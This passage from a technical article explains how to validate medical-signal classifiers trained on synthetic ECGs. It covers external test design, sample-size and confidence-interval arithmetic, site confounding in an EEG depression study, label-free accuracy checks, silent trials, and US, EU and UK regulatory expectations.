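The developer can also test the classifier on real normal ECGs, which are easy to obtain, by adding the simulator's oscillation, keeping the P waves visible, and calculating the spurious score. If the classifier changes 2% of its normal diagnoses to fibrillation after a sham edit and 70% after adding the oscillation, it relies heavily on the oscillation. To check whether it would react to any added wave, the developer can add one with the same power but a different shape and frequency.

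## Testing on real recordings before clinical use

A test on recordings from real patients measures how often the classifier is wrong for any reason, including faults nobody suspected, whereas a stress test can expose only artefacts that the developer has thought to alter. The patient test needs careful design, because a badly chosen set of recordings can make a poor classifier look good.

### Designing the test

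As in a careful TSTR experiment, the test patients' recordings should not have been used to train the generator or the classifier, or to choose the classifier's settings. A developer who trains only on synthetic recordings can easily overlook the patients whose recordings trained the generator. This is especially easy with public collections, because someone else's generator may have been trained on the same ECGs that the developer later uses for testing.

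The test recordings should come from several hospitals and several makes of device, preferably none of them used in development. Tests on outside data are still uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pre-trained networks to medical images, and confirmed an independent external test in only 173. Ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty, which indicates whether a network's predicted probabilities can be trusted.

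The results should also reflect how common the disease is in the clinic. A developer may need to over-represent ill patients to have enough of them, which is acceptable for measuring sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Precision then has to be recalculated for the clinic's own disease frequency $\pi$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{Se}\,\pi}{\text{Se}\,\pi+(1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, its precision (the share of positive results that are correct) is 95% when half the patients are ill, but 15% when one in a hundred is ill. These figures apply to a clinic only if its ill and healthy patients resemble those in the test. If the test includes only people with advanced disease and healthy volunteers, sensitivity and specificity will both look too high.

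The developer has to fix the decision threshold before the test. Otherwise, in a test with 12 ill patients, the developer could set it just below the lowest of their 12 scores and get a sensitivity of 100% from any classifier, even one that guesses. A threshold chosen on synthetic recordings may not suit real patients, so it is better to choose it using recordings from a separate group of real patients.

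Finally, the developer should report results by sex, age, hospital and device. A good average can hide a group in which the classifier fails.

### How many ill patients the test needs

Nonaka and Seita's test set had 12 recordings with atrial flutter. Suppose a classifier catches 12 out of 12 ill patients. If its true sensitivity is $p$, the chance of that result is $p^{12}$. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

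$$p^{12}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/12}\approx0.74$$

A classifier that misses about a quarter of ill patients would therefore still get a perfect score in about one test in 40.

The same calculation gives the number of ill patients $n$ needed to show that sensitivity is at least $L$, if the classifier catches all of them:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln L}$$

A lower limit of 90% takes 36 ill patients, 95% takes 72 and 99% takes 368. If the classifier catches only $k$ of the $n$ patients, the lower limit is the $p$ that solves

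$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.025$$

| Ill patients caught | Observed sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 62% to 99.8% |
| 36 of 36 | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

If 1% of a clinic's patients have the disease, finding 36 of them means recording about 3,600 people. Public collections may have too few cases. Bao and colleagues count 27 ECGs of supraventricular tachycardia in PTB-XL, and detecting all 27 would only show that sensitivity is above 87%. Using all 27 for testing would also leave none for training.

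The calculation counts independent patients, and several recordings from one person contain less information than the same number from different people. If each patient contributes $m$ recordings whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ recordings are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three recordings from each of 12 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the 36 recordings are worth 18, and a perfect score gives a lower limit of about 81%, not 90%.

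Each subgroup needs enough patients to be assessed separately. If the 12 ill patients are six men and six women, and the classifier detects all of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in each sex still extends down to 54%.

### A real test set can share the shortcut

An artefact that exists only in a simulator's output cannot help a classifier on real recordings. But real recordings also contain misleading patterns, and a large test set does not remove them. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a data set in which every diseased case was imaged with the same instrument. It warns that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the test data contain the same confounders as the development data.

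Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, collected resting EEGs from 416 people with major depression and 411 without it, at seven sites. Two sites contributed only healthy people, and three contributed almost only patients. When the team held out Site 1 for testing, a classifier that recognised only the site could have correctly diagnosed 662 (95%) of the 695 people at the other six sites.

They tested four classifiers: a small network that uses the signal's strength in different frequency bands, two large pre-trained EEG networks (LaBraM and EEGPT), and their own method, CRCC, which discourages the network from learning differences between sites. The table gives balanced accuracy for recordings made with eyes open. The cross-validation columns show results for new people from the sites used in training.

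| Classifier | Cross-validation without Site 1 | Site 1 | Cross-validation without Site 5 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.819 | 0.570 | 0.738 | 0.526 |
| LaBraM | 0.783 | 0.504 | 0.779 | 0.496 |
| EEGPT | 0.815 | 0.491 | 0.724 | 0.472 |
| CRCC | 0.832 | 0.645 | 0.816 | 0.563 |

The high cross-validation scores were measured at sites where site and diagnosis were linked in the same way as in training. The scores did not come from recognising individuals, because the team kept all of each person's recordings on one side of every split. At a new site without that link, three of the four classifiers did little better than guessing. The team did not alter the site cues directly to see whether the diagnoses changed, so differences between the patients at each site may also have contributed to the drop.

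Another problem at Site 1 is that staff recorded the patients in one period and the healthy people in another. A classifier could therefore tell the two groups apart by anything that changed in between, such as the state of the electrodes. A developer who trained and tested only on recordings from Site 1 would have no way to notice this. The team at Site 5 instead alternated between patients and healthy people under identical conditions.

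Wong and colleagues found that the Site 1 patients lie apart from everyone else in their plots, and they attribute the small network's higher score on Site 1 (0.570, against 0.526 on Site 5) to this separation. The scores are weak evidence for that explanation, because the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.08, as Site 1 had only 132 people and Site 5 had 60. With eyes closed, CRCC did slightly better at Site 5 than at Site 1.

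The study also shows how much choosing a classifier by its test results can raise its score. The team normally kept the version of CRCC that did best in cross-validation. When they instead picked the version that did best on the test site, balanced accuracy with eyes open rose from 0.645 to 0.775 at Site 1 and from 0.563 to 0.761 at Site 5. A developer could not expect those higher scores at another hospital, because the team used the same participants' data to select the classifier and to test it.

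ECGs are more standardised than EEGs, but they also differ by source. *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models* (Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2023) compared three collections: PTB-XL, Chapman and one from Georgia in the United States. All three contain standard clinical ECGs with 500 readings a second. The team took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 with a normal rhythm from each collection, matched them by age and sex, and used an algorithm to place similar ECGs close together on a map. The ECGs grouped partly by rhythm and partly by collection, even though the team had scaled them all to the same maximum height.

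They then trained networks on one collection and tested them on all three. For atrial fibrillation, average balanced accuracy was 0.80 on new ECGs from the training collection and 0.76 on the other two. It also fell by 0.04 for first-degree AV block, a delay between the atria and ventricles, and by 0.08 for predicting the patient's sex. Some of these losses may come from differences in how doctors labelled the ECGs. The losses are a useful comparison for networks trained on synthetic recordings, because accuracy can drop by 0.04 at a new hospital even with real training data.

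The test should include real recordings from a collection that the generator was not trained on, because a generator can copy shortcuts from its training data into the synthetic recordings. For example, Mussabayeva and colleagues showed experimentally that the recording device in PTB-XL is linked to the diagnosis. A generator that imitates PTB-XL closely may reproduce each device's marks along with that link. A classifier trained on its output could then use those marks to diagnose real PTB-XL patients correctly but fail on patients elsewhere.

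Developers can also check the test set by trying to predict the diagnosis from the device, hospital and recording date alone. If they can, they should compare ill and healthy people recorded on the same device in the same weeks.

### What unlabelled recordings can reveal

Hospitals usually have many more recordings than confirmed diagnoses. Unlabelled recordings can show that something is wrong, but without further assumptions they cannot show that a classifier works. Two clinics could have identical recordings but different true diagnoses, and any method that looks only at the recordings would give both the same answer, however many it had. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for methods that set a separate threshold for each diagnosis. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed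 when the shift is arbitrary.

The simplest check is to compare the classifier's outputs on patients with its outputs on synthetic recordings. If it flags a share $f$ of patients and a share $\pi$ are ill, its sensitivity cannot exceed $f/\pi$. In the earlier worked example, the rule that relied on the artefact caught 0.6% of ill patients and wrongly flagged 0.08% of healthy people. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, it would flag about 0.13% of all patients, so its sensitivity could be at most 1.3%. The developer would know, without confirming any diagnoses, that the classifier had failed. But a classifier that flags 10% of patients would pass this check even if it flagged the wrong ones.

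A more formal version estimates how common the disease is from the classifier's outputs. It assumes that only the class frequencies change (prior probability shift, also called label shift). The estimate is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{f-(1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

with sensitivity and specificity measured on the training source. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a different estimator and reports that it is more accurate than a standard method, but tests it only on handwritten digits and small photographs. A generator artefact violates the assumption behind all such estimates. In the worked example, the formula would give a disease frequency of 0.05% when the true figure is 10%. That would alert a developer who knows the clinic, but one who trusted the formula would conclude that hardly anyone there was ill.

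Accuracy can also be estimated from the classifier's confidence. If its probabilities are correct, it is right for 90% of the patients it diagnoses with 90% confidence, so its average confidence over all patients estimates its accuracy. Networks tend to be overconfident, especially when one class is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and Mobarak I., 2026) corrects for this by adjusting the confidence for each class separately. Its tool, MOVAL, estimated accuracy, F1 and other scores better than earlier methods on natural and medical images whose acquisition conditions had changed.

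Such an adjustment is unreliable when the classifier is confidently wrong for a reason absent from the data used to adjust it. In the worked example, the rule's probabilities are exactly right on synthetic recordings, so adjusting them on more synthetic recordings would change nothing. On the clinic's patients, its average confidence would be about 99.9%, but its accuracy would be 90%. It would miss nearly every ill patient, and its average confidence that an ill patient was healthy would be more than 99%.

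Ranking several classifiers is easier than estimating how accurate any of them is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for a new hospital without using that hospital's diagnoses. In the best case, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.943, meaning only two adjacent models were swapped. However, a ranking does not show whether the top model is good enough to use, and it may be misleading if all the candidates learned the same artefact.

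### Running the classifier silently

In a silent trial, the classifier processes recordings from the clinic as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output. They diagnose and treat patients as usual, and the developer later compares their diagnoses with the classifier's. This tests the classifier on the clinic's devices, patients and disease frequency, and its errors cannot affect anyone's care.

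The comparison depends on reliable diagnoses for every patient, including those the classifier classified as healthy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and the classifier flags 60 people, 50 of them correctly. If the developer follows up only those 60, they will measure a precision of 83% but won't find the 50 ill patients the classifier missed. Reviewing only low-confidence classifications has the same weakness, because nobody would check the high-confidence mistakes.

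If confirming every diagnosis is too expensive, the developer can check a random sample of the patients the classifier did not flag. The sample has to be large, because in this example 500 of the 9,940 unflagged patients would include only two or three of those missed. Clinicians may also overlook some of the cases the classifier missed, and the trial would then count those patients as correctly classified.

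Silent trials take a long time when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have the disease, a clinic that records 20 patients a day would need about 180 working days to record 36 patients who have it. Because clinicians never see the output, the trial also cannot show whether they would use it well.

### What regulators ask about synthetic data

Baschet, Marque and colleagues, in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (2026), found that regulators have no agreed criteria for when synthetic patients are acceptable evidence for a medical device. They propose that every cardiology study using synthetic data should report how closely the data resemble real data, how well models trained on the data perform on real data, and how well the data protect privacy, with results for subgroups.

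In the United States, a developer must satisfy the FDA that a device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency's most specific text on synthetic data is the January 2025 draft, which is nonbinding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the draft a top priority for the following 12 months.

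Under the draft, developers who submit synthetic data should explain "how the data were generated and why they are fit-for-purpose". Test data should be kept from the model's developers and should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for confidence intervals and for results by patient group, site and equipment. Simulated data may have a role in checking whether a device gives consistent results, according to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, but consistent results are not necessarily accurate diagnoses.

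The European Union has binding rules, though some do not apply yet. Medical devices must already meet the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's purpose. Developers would have to show that synthetic recordings meet that standard.

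The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations for AI covered by product-safety law to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary. The European Commission had proposed in December 2025 to make the Act largely inapplicable to medical devices, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 not to do so. The Commission may still limit particular obligations where product law already gives equivalent protection.

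In the United Kingdom, the binding text is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. They cover AI used as a medical device, as the regulator, the MHRA, explains in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. The most detailed British text on synthetic data is *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the views of an expert group convened by the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation. It is not official guidance, and it deals mainly with tables of patient data, not signals.

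The group advises that evidence should not usually be purely synthetic "unless there is a very strong justification to do so", and that manufacturers should generally rely less on synthetic data as a device's risk rises. They should also prevent the same synthetic data from leaking between training, tuning and validation. Manufacturers who relied on synthetic data before approval may need to do extra monitoring afterwards. According to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE*, a national commission is advising the MHRA on a new framework for AI in healthcare, which is due to be published in 2026.
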